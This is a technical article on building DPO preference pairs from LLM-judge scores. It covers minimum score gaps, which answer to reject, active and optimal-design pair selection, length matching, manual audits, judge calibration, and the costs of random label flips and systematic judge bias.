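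The minimum gap protects against wrong labels. If a judge gives the same answer 8 on one run and 9 on the next, a one-point gap is poor evidence that two answers differ in quality. Noise also produces a wider range of scores among eight candidates than among four, so a minimum gap suited to four is too lenient for eight. The filter removes prompts that the policy already answers well, but it also discards real differences that are too small to show on a ten-point scale. For example, five answers to the second prompt scored 9, and some of them may be better than others.

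Filtering can also change the mix of prompts. LLM-jp-4 can reason at low, medium or high effort, and the training set contains answers at all three settings. One collection of Japanese mathematics problems yielded 2,251 pairs at low effort, 1,200 at medium and 478 at high. If the project started with similar numbers of prompts at each setting, a likely reason for the drop is that more reasoning makes all four answers correct more often, which leaves no gap between their scores. The same collection yielded only 1,328, 750 and 324 pairs for the larger model, which should also make fewer mistakes.

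A developer should check how a judge's scores are distributed before setting cut-offs. For example, if the judge rarely gives less than 7, a minimum of 7 removes almost nothing.

### Which answer to reject

A developer can reject a random lower-scoring answer, as in Tülu 3, or one at a fixed distance below the average score, instead of the lowest-scoring answer. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, looked for an alternative because pairing the best answer with the worst eventually became less effective as they sampled more candidates. They used a reward model to score Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to UltraFeedback prompts, then trained Llama with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 45.2% with 5 candidates per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

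Xiao and colleagues then sampled 200 answers per prompt and computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each prompt's scores. From each set they took the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and the ones closest to $\mu$, $\mu\pm\sigma$ and $\mu\pm2\sigma$. These seven points allow 21 pairings, and they trained four models on each. The table gives length-corrected win rates for models trained on pairs where the highest-scoring answer is the chosen one. Both base models had already had some supervised fine-tuning.

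| Rejected answer | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.5 | 23.8 | 6.9 | 17.6 |
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| At $\mu-2\sigma$ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| At $\mu-\sigma$ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| At $\mu$ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| At $\mu+\sigma$ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| At $\mu+2\sigma$ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

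Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the answer at $\mu-2\sigma$, which gave the best result in every column. For the two Llama models, rejecting an average answer worked almost as well, and only Mistral-7B-Instruct clearly benefited from rejecting a worse one. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or so mean little. The clearest failures came from rejecting answers at $\mu+2\sigma$, which were nearly as good as the chosen ones.

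It is less obvious why the lowest-scoring of 200 answers is a poor choice. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the training loss fell furthest on these pairs while the policies did worse. Their mathematical argument for this is weak, since it puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which contains only the policy's implicit rewards. Another possible explanation is that the lowest-scoring answer is often an outlier, such as garbled text that the policy almost never writes. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that the DPO loss is lowest when the rejected answer's probability is close to zero, regardless of the chosen answer's probability. Training on outliers could therefore reduce the loss mostly by lowering the probability of text that was already rare.

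Theory also gives some support to rejecting ordinary answers. In the formula of Pan and colleagues for the policy that minimises the DPO loss, suppose the rejected answers are plain samples from the reference model, so that $\pi_l=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ is 1. Then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)=\pi_w(y\mid x)$$

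and the best policy simply reproduces the distribution of chosen answers. At the smaller values of $\beta$ that developers normally use, it overshoots in the same direction. The formula also suggests why the exact choice of rejected answer often matters little. Two sets of rejected answers that differ only in text rarely found among the chosen answers give similar ratios where it counts. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Khaki and colleagues in which rejecting the worst answer and rejecting a random one gave similar results.

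With eight candidates, the $\mu-2\sigma$ rule almost always picks the lowest-scoring answer. If scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations below the mean, and only 17% of prompts have any candidate below $\mu-2\sigma$. It takes about 28 candidates for the lowest to average two standard deviations below. In the first prompt in the opening table, the mean is 6.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the target is 3.5 and the nearest candidate is the one that scored 4. A rule that rejects a random candidate could pick the one that scored 8, just one point below the chosen answer, so it also needs a minimum gap.

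Xiao and colleagues also propose a simpler rule for large samples, which is to choose the best candidate overall and reject the lowest-scoring of five drawn at random. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, but on average it is only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The rule probably works because the exact position of the rejected response matters little. Win rates mostly rose as the number of candidates grew from 5 to 200, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell slightly after 100.

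Sampling 80 times as many candidates improved results by only about one to four points. With 400 candidates per prompt and the rejected answer at $\mu-2\sigma$, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1%. Pairing the best and worst of five candidates gave 45.2% in Xiao and colleagues' own run and 48.2% in the earlier work whose set-up they followed. For a developer with four to eight candidates per prompt, pairing the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring is a sensible default.

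### Choosing pairs before labelling them

When the judge has already scored every candidate, the developer can select pairs without further labeling. If labels are expensive, for example because experts provide them, the developer has to choose which pairs to label before knowing which answer is better. *Active selection* uses a model's predictions to pick the pairs that should be most informative.

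*Random Is Hard to Beat*, from April 2026, compares one such method with random selection in online DPO, where the current policy generates new candidates throughout training. The active method first picks the prompts whose sampled answers are least predictable under the policy, measured by their average negative log probability. From the answers to those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The random method picks pairs at random, and a judge labels the same number of pairs for both.

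The experiments covered four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, three kinds of prompts and several judges, with three runs per setting. Random selection had a higher average win rate against the starting model than active selection in 17 of 27 settings, including all six with a GPT-5 model as the judge. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on UltraFeedback prompts with GPT-5 as the judge, random selection won 54.7% of comparisons and active selection won 49.0%. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

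Active selection prevented some failures, but not reliably. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with Beaver-7B, a safety reward model, as the judge, its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with random pairs, though this varied greatly between runs. With active selection, its accuracy stayed the same. But when Llama-3.2-3B was trained on UltraFeedback prompts with a small, weak judge, it lost 9.4 points on average with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection.

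The comparison tests only one active method, which appears to have a weakness. It favours pairs that the policy already separates widely, and when the label agrees with the policy, the factor that scales the DPO gradient is small for these pairs.

#### Optimal design

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, found that selection does help, under different assumptions. In their June 2026 paper, people provide the labels, the developer generates all the answers in advance, and all the labelling happens in one batch. They use optimal design, a branch of statistics concerned with getting the most information from a fixed number of measurements. A design $D$ assigns each possible pair a probability of selection. With enough labels, the trained policy's expected shortfall from the best possible policy is, up to constants,

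$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. $\Sigma_D$ is the average of $gg^{\top}$ over the selected pairs, where $g$ is the gradient of the difference in implicit reward between a pair's two answers. It measures how much the labels reveal about each direction in which the weights could move, and $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. $I$ measures how strongly each direction affects the policy's behaviour. A good design concentrates labels on directions that matter and that other pairs reveal little about.

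Suppose 90% of the available pairs differ only in tone and 10% only in accuracy, and both qualities matter equally. If each pair is equally informative about the quality in which it differs, random selection gives a trace of $1/0.9+1/0.1=11.1$. Dividing the labels evenly between the two kinds of pair gives $1/0.5+1/0.5=4$. Random selection would need 2.8 times as many labels for the same expected shortfall.

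The exact formula uses the weights of the best policy, which are unknown, so Han and colleagues substitute the starting model's weights. They prove that this works nearly as well if the two are close. In a test on film reviews, GPT-2-large wrote eight candidates for each of 175 prompts, and the design selected one pair per prompt. Policies trained on these pairs earned more reward than policies trained on arbitrary pairs, for the same drift from the starting model. In a second test, they trained Pythia-2.8B on half or 60% of 160,800 existing pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with the data set's chosen answers, and preferred the model's answers more often when it had been trained on selected pairs than on arbitrary ones. GPT-2-large and Pythia-2.8B are small and old, so the results may not carry over to current models.

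*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) showed that the way pairs are selected can let a judge's biases into the training data. Suppose a judge overrates long answers to coding questions and underrates long answers in chat by the same amount. The errors cancel in an even mix of the two, but if the selection method picks mostly coding pairs, the training data will favour long answers.

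They model the probability that a person prefers the first answer as $\sigma(X^{\top}\theta)$ and the judge's probability as $\sigma(X^{\top}\theta+W^{\top}a)$. $X$ describes how the answers differ, $\theta$ represents human preferences, $W$ holds the features that sway the judge, and $a$ is the strength of the bias. The information that the labels provide about human preferences is then

$$A-C D^{-1}C^{\top}$$

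where $A$ is the information they would provide if the bias were known, $D$ is their information about the bias, and $C$ is the overlap between the two. (This $D$ is a matrix, not a design.) A pair therefore counts for less when human preferences and judge bias would affect its label in the same way.

Du and colleagues tested this on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The data also included labels from 17 judge models. They fitted small reward models using 32 to 512 new human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels, but did not train a language model. They measured loss as how far the policy implied by the fitted rewards fell short of one based on a separate estimate of human preferences. The bias-aware design had 59% less loss than random pairs and 29% less than a similar design that ignored the bias. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain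 outcomes nearly tripled the loss. But accuracy in predicting held-out human choices hardly changed, at 58.3% for the bias-aware design and 58.2% for random pairs.

The method also needs enough earlier human labels to learn the bias. In a simulation, it did worse than the design that ignored bias when there were few earlier labels, equally well when there were about as many earlier labels as new ones, and better once there were twice as many.

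#### Why the results differ

Two other studies favour selection. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) took candidate answers from 30 open models. A group of small reward networks predicted each answer's score and how uncertain that prediction was, and the method picked two answers that were likely to differ widely in score. A judge labelled the pair, and the labels improved the predictions for the next batch. The resulting data matched or beat data from simpler selection rules with as little as one sixth of the labels. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), active selection beat five alternatives, including random selection, at training a reward model to pick the best of eight answers.

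| Study | Source of answers | Labels from | Labels train | Compared with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Current policy | Judges | Policy | Usually no better |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 other models | Judge | Policy and reward model | Better |
| Han and colleagues | Fixed pool | People, in principle | Policy | Better than arbitrary pairs |
| Du and colleagues | Fixed archive | People and judges | Reward model | Lower loss, same accuracy |

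The source of the answers may explain much of the disagreement. Thirty models produce a mix of excellent, poor and nearly identical answers, so random selection wastes many labels. Candidates from a single policy are more alike, and training keeps producing new ones, so a badly chosen pair does little harm. The price of a label matters too. Several minutes of computing can be worthwhile if it saves an expert's time, but not if it only saves a few cheap judge calls. Random pairs, or pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, are therefore the better starting point for the automated pipeline.

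### Matching length

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues also remove a pair if one final answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This limits how much the policy can learn from a judge's preference for long answers. The ratio allows larger differences between longer answers, while Olmo 3's 100-token limit is the same at any length and so is proportionally stricter for longer answers.

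Neither limit controls which answer is longer. If the chosen answer is 1.3 times as long as the rejected one in nine pairs out of ten, those pairs all pass the LLM-jp-4 limit, and the model still learns to write longer answers. DPO can greatly exaggerate a small, consistent difference. In one case, training on a preference for three headings over two led a model to write 81. A developer should count how often the chosen answer is the longer one and, if the imbalance is large, drop some of those pairs at random. Forcing an exact balance would be a mistake on tasks where a complete answer needs more words.

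Reasoning models need a further check on length, because the DPO loss sums the log probabilities of the whole response, including the reasoning. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues told the judge not to penalise differences in reasoning length, and their limit covers only final answers, so chosen and rejected responses can still differ consistently in reasoning length.

### Several pairs from one prompt

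Eight candidates form 28 possible pairs. For the first prompt in the opening table, 14 of them have a chosen answer that scored above 6 and a gap of at least 2 points. The answer that scored 9 is chosen in six of these, so if the judge overrated it, the same mistake enters the data up to six times. Each answer that scored 7 is chosen in two pairs and rejected in one, so its updates partly cancel. If every qualifying pair were used, prompts with a wide spread of scores would also dominate the data set, because a prompt with a narrow spread might supply only one pair.

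The extra pairs seem to add little. Lambert and colleagues saw no improvement in average performance when they made six times as many pairs from the same prompts. If prompts are scarce, a developer can pair the best answer with the worst and the second best with the second worst, using each answer only once. In this example, that gives 9 over 4 and 8 over 5. The next pair, 7 over 6, is below the minimum gap.

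### Checking the finished set by hand

A gap in scores doesn't guarantee a correct label. When Liu and Wang had DeepSeek-V4-Flash score 41,388 pairs that already had preference labels, it gave the preferred answer the lower score in about 20% of them and gave both answers the same score in about 5%. Removing the ties would still have left the 20% where the scores contradicted the label. Some of the original labels may have been wrong, but a person should still read part of any finished set.

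The reader should compare the two answers before seeing which one is labeled "chosen". A random sample of 100 pairs gives a rough estimate of the error rate. If ten labels are wrong, the true rate is probably between 5% and 17%, and if none are, it could still be as high as 3%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of pairs, the reader needs to check about 300 pairs.

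Reading extra pairs from groups that are likely to contain errors also helps. These include pairs that barely passed the minimum score gap, pairs with the widest gaps, and pairs in which the chosen answer is much longer. They shouldn't count towards the overall error rate, because they aren't typical. Some faults are easy to miss in the scores but obvious on reading, such as an answer that stops mid-sentence, two near-copies with very different scores, or a false claim that both answers share. Reading a sample of the dropped prompts shows whether the filters are removing a whole subject or kind of request.

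If the same fault keeps appearing, deleting the examples the reader found leaves other faulty examples, which nobody has read, in the data. The developer should fix the rubric, judge or selection rule that caused the fault, rebuild the pairs and read a new sample.

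## What calibration the judge needs

How accurate the judge's scores must be depends on how the developer uses them. DPO only requires the judge to pick the better of two answers. A filter with a minimum score needs an 8 to indicate the same quality on every prompt. A loss that treats a score of 0.8 as a probability needs verdicts with that score to be right 80% of the time.

| Use of the scores | What has to be right | Example of a harmful error |
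|---|---|---|
| Picking the best and worst answer to one prompt | The order of the answers to that prompt | The best answer scores below a mediocre one |
| Minimum scores and margins across prompts | A common scale for all prompts | Legal answers score two points lower than equally good chat answers |
| Soft labels, weighted losses, rewards used at face value | True probabilities or amounts | The judge reports 99% but is right 80% of the time |

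### Order, scale and probability

LLM-jp-4's rule keeps a prompt only if the highest score is above 6 and the gap between the highest and lowest scores is at least 2. It drops a prompt whose eight answers score 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, but would keep it if the judge scored every answer 2 points higher. The best and worst answers would be the same in both cases, and the gap would still be 5, so DPO would train on the same pair. A judge that scores some prompts more generously than others therefore changes which prompts enter the data, even if it gets every label right.

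Stretching or compressing the scale also changes the margins. If a judge spreads its scores half as widely on legal questions as on chat, a minimum gap of 2 removes some legal pairs that differ in quality as much as chat pairs it keeps.

A *soft label* replaces "chosen" and "rejected" with a probability $q$ that the first answer is better. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists three ways to get one from a judge: repeat the comparison and average the verdicts, ask for a number, or read off the probabilities the judge assigns to the two possible verdicts. A natural extension of the DPO loss is then

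$$-q\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=q$. Since the implicit reward is $\beta$ times a log ratio, the loss aims at a log-ratio gap of $\ln\!\big(q/(1-q)\big)/\beta$. This gap measures how much more training has raised the log probability of the first answer than that of the second. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the target is 13.9 for a label of 0.8 and 46.0 for a label of 0.99. If the judge reports 0.99 for verdicts that are right 80% of the time, training aims more than three times too far.

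Averaging repeated verdicts doesn't guarantee an accurate probability either. Rubric-ARM picked the wrong college answer in every repeat, so averaging would have given that answer a probability of 100%.

GRPO needs less calibration from the judge than a soft label does, but ranking the answers correctly isn't enough. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) uses a rubric score between 0 and 1 directly as the reward, then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Adding a constant to every score in the group, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, therefore has no effect, but changing the relative spacing does. For example, four answers scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0 get normalised rewards of −1.0, −0.3, −0.3 and 1.7. If the judge gives the middle two 0.9 instead, the order is the same, but the rewards become −1.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so GRPO makes those two answers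 more likely instead of less likely.

A judge can get better at ranking attempts without its scores getting closer to the true rewards. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares two judges, RubricForge and G-Eval, on 56 attempts at WebShop, a simulated online shop with graded rewards. RubricForge's scores had a higher rank correlation with the true rewards (0.41 against 0.37) but were further from them on average (0.34 against 0.29). It tended to give clearly low or high scores, such as 0.2 or 1.0, which separate good attempts from bad ones but miss the grades in between. With so few attempts, the difference in ranking could be due to chance.

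*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge trained with one reward for picking the better answer and another for accurate scores. Calibration kept improving during training when accuracy did not. In 78% of groups, all the sampled verdicts picked the same answer, so they earned the same reward for their pick, but their calibration rewards could still differ.

### What random label errors cost

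Suppose a judge reverses each label at random with probability $e$, called the *flip rate*. If people would prefer the first answer with probability $p$, the labels favour it with probability

$$(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=e+(1-2e)\,p$$

For a preference that is always true, $p$ is 1 and the labels show $1-e$. DPO then aims at a log-ratio gap of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

| Flip rate | Share of labels that are right | Target gap at $\beta=0.1$ | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
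|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | No limit | 1 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 22.0 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 80% | 13.9 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 70% | 8.5 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 60% | 4.1 | 25 times |

The last column is $1/(1-2e)^2$, from the analysis in *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024). It applies to a simplified policy trained with the corrected loss described below.

Even a target of 13.9 would make the better answer about a million times likelier, relative to the worse one, than it was under the reference model. Random label errors do more damage before training reaches that target. At the first step, every pair has equal weight, so if a fifth of the labels are wrong, the average update is only 60% as large as it would be with clean labels. Each pair also usually has only one label, and a large model that makes several passes over the data can memorise the wrong labels, so the errors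 no longer average out.

#### Correcting the loss

Chowdhury and colleagues correct for the flips by subtracting some of the loss for the opposite label:

$$L_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{(1-e)\,L(y_w,y_l)-e\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}$$

Here $L(y_w,y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss for the label as given, and $L(y_l,y_w)$ is the loss with the two answers swapped. At a flip rate of 0.2, the corrected loss is $1.33\,L(y_w,y_l) - 0.33\,L(y_l,y_w)$. When this loss is averaged over right and wrong labels, the swapped terms cancel, leaving exactly the clean loss.

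The correction requires the flip rate, which must be below one half and the same for every pair. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the developer knows it, and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice. The developer can also estimate it from an audit set. The correction adds $e/(1-2e)$ to the factor that scales every update. Because it does not identify which labels are wrong, it also enlarges the updates that move the model in the wrong direction. For a single pair, the corrected loss can also fall without limit, which makes memorising labels more dangerous than in plain DPO.

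An older variant, *conservative DPO*, adds the swapped loss instead of subtracting it. With a flip rate of 0.2, it treats every label as 80% certain. Because the labels are already wrong a fifth of the time, this counts the noise twice and lowers the target for a preference that is always true from 13.9 to 7.5.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested these losses on a simple task, training GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. They used 10,000 preferences and flipped each label with a probability of 40%. A sentiment model supplied the true reward. After 1,000 steps, plain DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and the corrected loss 0.99, which matched DPO trained on clean labels.

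Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and flipped up to 30% of the labels. The table gives win rates against DPO on the unflipped labels, averaged over three runs, with a reward model as the judge.

| Loss | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
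|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | not run | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Corrected loss | not run | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Even with the exact flip rate, the corrected loss undid only part of the damage. The last two methods try to identify which labels are wrong. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses the policy's own implicit rewards during training to estimate whether each label is right, flipped or actually a tie. Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO gives every pair a reliability weight and lowers it only if the partly trained policy strongly contradicts the label.

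PLC-DPO and RW-DPO both performed well despite the flipped labels, but perhaps not because they found the errors. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than random corrections would have. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels, but at least half of the labels it flagged were in fact correct. Both methods also beat DPO when trained on UltraFeedback's original labels, although those contain some errors too.

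Luo and colleagues also prove that it is hard to tell from a single label whether that label is wrong. If half of all labels are flipped, then even for someone who knows one answer's exact Bradley–Terry lead $d$ over the other, the best possible guess about whether a given label is flipped is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. That is 27% for a lead of one point and 5% for three. When the judge is a model, a developer can have it judge the same pair again.

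### What selecting on noisy scores costs

A single flip rate doesn't capture the differences between pairs, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. In a best-and-worst pipeline, the probability of a wrong label depends strongly on the gap between the two scores.

Suppose the true quality of a prompt's candidates follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\tau$, and each judgment adds independent noise with standard deviation $\nu$. If the judge scores every answer $n$ times and the developer averages the scores, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of eight scores is

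$$\text{apparent gap}=2.85\sqrt{\tau^2+\nu^2/n}$$

because the extremes of eight draws from a bell curve lie on average 2.85 standard deviations apart. Only part of this gap is real:

$$\text{true gap}=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\nu^2/n}\times\text{apparent gap}$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality, and the rest of the gap is noise. With $\tau$ and $\nu$ both equal to 1:

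| Judgments per answer | Apparent gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.03 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 3.49 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 3.12 | 2.60 |
| Noiseless judge | 2.85 | 2.85 |

With a better judge, the two responses in a pair differ less in judged score but more in true quality. A developer who compares two judges by the average score margin of their pairs could therefore pick the worse one.

Most of the labels are still correct despite this noise. With one judgment per answer, the judge would order two random candidates correctly 75% of the time, but it would reverse only about 4% of best-and-worst pairs. With two judgments per answer, that falls to about 1%. The error rate on random audit pairs can therefore be much higher than the error rate in the finished data. But a pair with an apparent gap of only 1 has a 31% chance of being labeled wrongly.

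Thresholds are affected more, because the best of the eight answers appears to be 2.0 points above the average when it is really only 1.0 above. A minimum top score therefore lets through answers that scored well by luck. A minimum gap is also a poor way to detect candidates that barely differ. If the true spread drops from 1 to 0.5 and the noise stays at 1, the apparent gap between the top and bottom answers falls by only a fifth, from 4.03 to 3.18, while the true gap falls by two thirds, from 2.01 to 0.64. Judging those two answers again and applying the thresholds only to the new scores removes this inflation.

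### Why bias doesn't average out

Now suppose the judge has no random noise but gives points for length. Its score is the true quality plus a length bonus, which also has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to quality. The apparent gap is again 4.03 and the true gap in quality 2.01, but the other half of the apparent gap is now a real difference in length. The chosen answer is the longer one in about 96% of pairs, so training on them favors length as much as quality. Judging each answer five times doesn't help, because the judge adds the same bonus every time.

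More data doesn't correct a judge's systematic bias. Flipping labels at random with probability $e$ still leaves two equally good answers at 50–50, since $e+(1-2e)/2=1/2$. But a judge that picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time gives DPO a target gap of 4.1 at $\beta=0.1$, which would multiply the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one's by 58. With 100 such pairs, the standard error of that 60% is about five points. With 10,000 it is half a point, so the policy learns the wrong preference more reliably.

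*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same argument about human raters whose shared conditions push their preferences in one direction. The same formula turns a seemingly negligible shift in one of its examples, from 50% to 53%, into a factor of 3.3.

Luo and colleagues found in a simulation that the corrected losses do little about bias. They fitted a simple linear preference model after flipping labels either at random or according to a feature unrelated to the true preference, and measured error as the angle between the learned and true preference directions. The error was 0.15 with correct labels. For both DPO and the corrected loss, it rose to 0.38 with random flips and 0.59 with feature-linked flips. RW-DPO did only slightly better on the feature-linked flips, at 0.57. Correcting for a known flip rate changes the strength of the learned preferences but not their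 direction.

A perfectly calibrated judge can still be biased. Du and colleagues prove that calibration on a reference sample doesn't rule out errors tied to particular features. Suppose a judge reports 70% confidence in its favoured answer for a large group of pairs. In half of them it favours the longer answer, and people agree 60% of the time. In the other half it favours the shorter one, and people agree 80% of the time. Overall the judge is right 70% of the time, as reported, but it overrates the longer answer in both halves. If the selection rule keeps mostly pairs in which the longer answer is favoured, the judge will be right closer to 60% of the time while still reporting 70%.

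### Errors among the best answers

Training with two judges that order the same share of pairs correctly can produce very different policies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that the result depends on whether the judge can tell excellent answers from merely good ones.

Their theory gives every answer a true quality $u$ equal to its percentile among the starting model's answers, from 0 to 1. The judge may shuffle these values, so that an answer of quality $u$ gets the score $f(u)$, but the scores as a whole are still spread evenly from 0 to 1. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under a drift penalty multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. Its win rate against the starting model is then

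$$\frac{\int_0^1 f^{-1}(s)\,e^{s/\beta}\,ds}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where $f^{-1}(s)$ is the true quality of an answer that scores $s$. The exponential gives high scores far more weight than low ones. The policy's overall drift from the starting model is the same whatever the shuffle, so the comparison between judges is fair.

Take one judge that exactly reverses the order of the better half of the answers, and another that reverses the worse half. Each orders 75% of pairs correctly. The formula gives these win rates:

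| Judge | Weak optimisation ($\beta=1$) | Strong optimisation ($\beta=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect order | 58.2% | 90.0% |
| Worse half reversed | 56.6% | 89.8% |
| Better half reversed | 55.6% | 59.5% |

Under strong optimisation, errors among the worse answers barely reduce the gain, while errors among the better ones remove three quarters of it. Under weak optimisation, both kinds of error reduce the gain by about the same amount. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) reaches a compatible result by a different method. It shows that the first gains from optimising a score depend on the score's overall correlation with human ratings. As optimisation gets stronger, a further term matters more, and this term can differ between equally correlated scores.

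#### The experiments

Zhang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the prompt alone, then refine them by looking for differences between answers from other models. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO using each version of the rubrics and measured its win rate against Qwen3-8B on health questions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They also measured how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of strong answers from Qwen3-8B and pairs of weak answers from the base model.

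| Rubric | Agreement, strong answers (%) | Agreement, weak answers (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 40.3 | 66.2 | 21.7 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 42.2 | 67.9 | 22.4 |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 45.8 | 66.7 | 26.5 |
| Refined with four excellent pairs | 49.2 | 68.9 | 31.4 |
| Four excellent pairs from varied models | 47.9 | 69.8 | 34.4 |

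Ties count as errors, so figures below 50% don't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. Refining the rubrics with a single pair of excellent answers improved their accuracy in ranking strong answers by 5.5 points and weak answers by only half a point, and the win rate rose by nearly five points. In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained on the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer.

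The results fit the theory but don't rule out other explanations. Further refinement raised agreement on weak answers as well as strong ones. The rubric behind the best policy agreed with GPT-4.1 on strong answers slightly less often than the rubric behind the second-best policy. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the results, though scores on HealthBench, which uses criteria from experts, also rose from 0.30 to 0.35.

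Independent work supports the broader claim that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to how much a policy will improve. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models by reinforcement learning with 13 different reward models, using another reward model as the ground truth. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the policy's true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. It usually rose when they didn't count ranking errors in which the worse answer still scored below the policy's average, since training makes such answers less likely anyway.

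They also found that middling scores can do harm. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, one much easier than the other. The policy could learn only the easier instruction when each earned half a point, but it could learn both when answers had to follow both to earn anything. The opposite happened with some pairs of instructions, so partial credit isn't always harmful.

Picking the best of several answers is also harder than ordering a pair. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, one of the strongest reward models ordered 70% of pairs correctly, but no model picked the best of four answers more than about 49% of the time.

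#### What this means for DPO pairs

The theory and these experiments concern reinforcement learning on a score. DPO also trains on the rejected answer, so judge errors among the worse answers might seem as harmful as errors among the better ones. With eight candidates and a perfect judge, the chosen answer lies on average at the 89th percentile of quality and the rejected one at the 11th. If the judge reverses the order of answers above the 50th percentile, the chosen answer drops to the 61st. If it reverses the order of those below, the chosen answer stays at the 89th and the rejected one rises to the 39th. The gap between the chosen and rejected answers is 50 percentile points in both cases.

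Pan and colleagues found that the chosen answer matters more, which suggests that the two cases still differ. The finding also held on a second set of prompts, where better chosen answers added 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and changing the rejected ones moved the score by less than two points. Mistakes about which answer is best should therefore do more harm than mistakes about which is worst, and extra judgments are most useful for the top few candidates.

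### Is the right order enough for DPO?

There is a good case that ranking answers correctly is enough. The DPO loss contains no scores, and Tülu 3's five judges produced similar policies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that perfect ranking is always optimal for picking the best of several answers, which is how the pipeline finds its chosen ones. It also proves that in reinforcement learning a perfectly ranking reward model can do worse than a less accurate one. If its scores for different answers are nearly equal, the policy has little to learn from, a problem DPO avoids.

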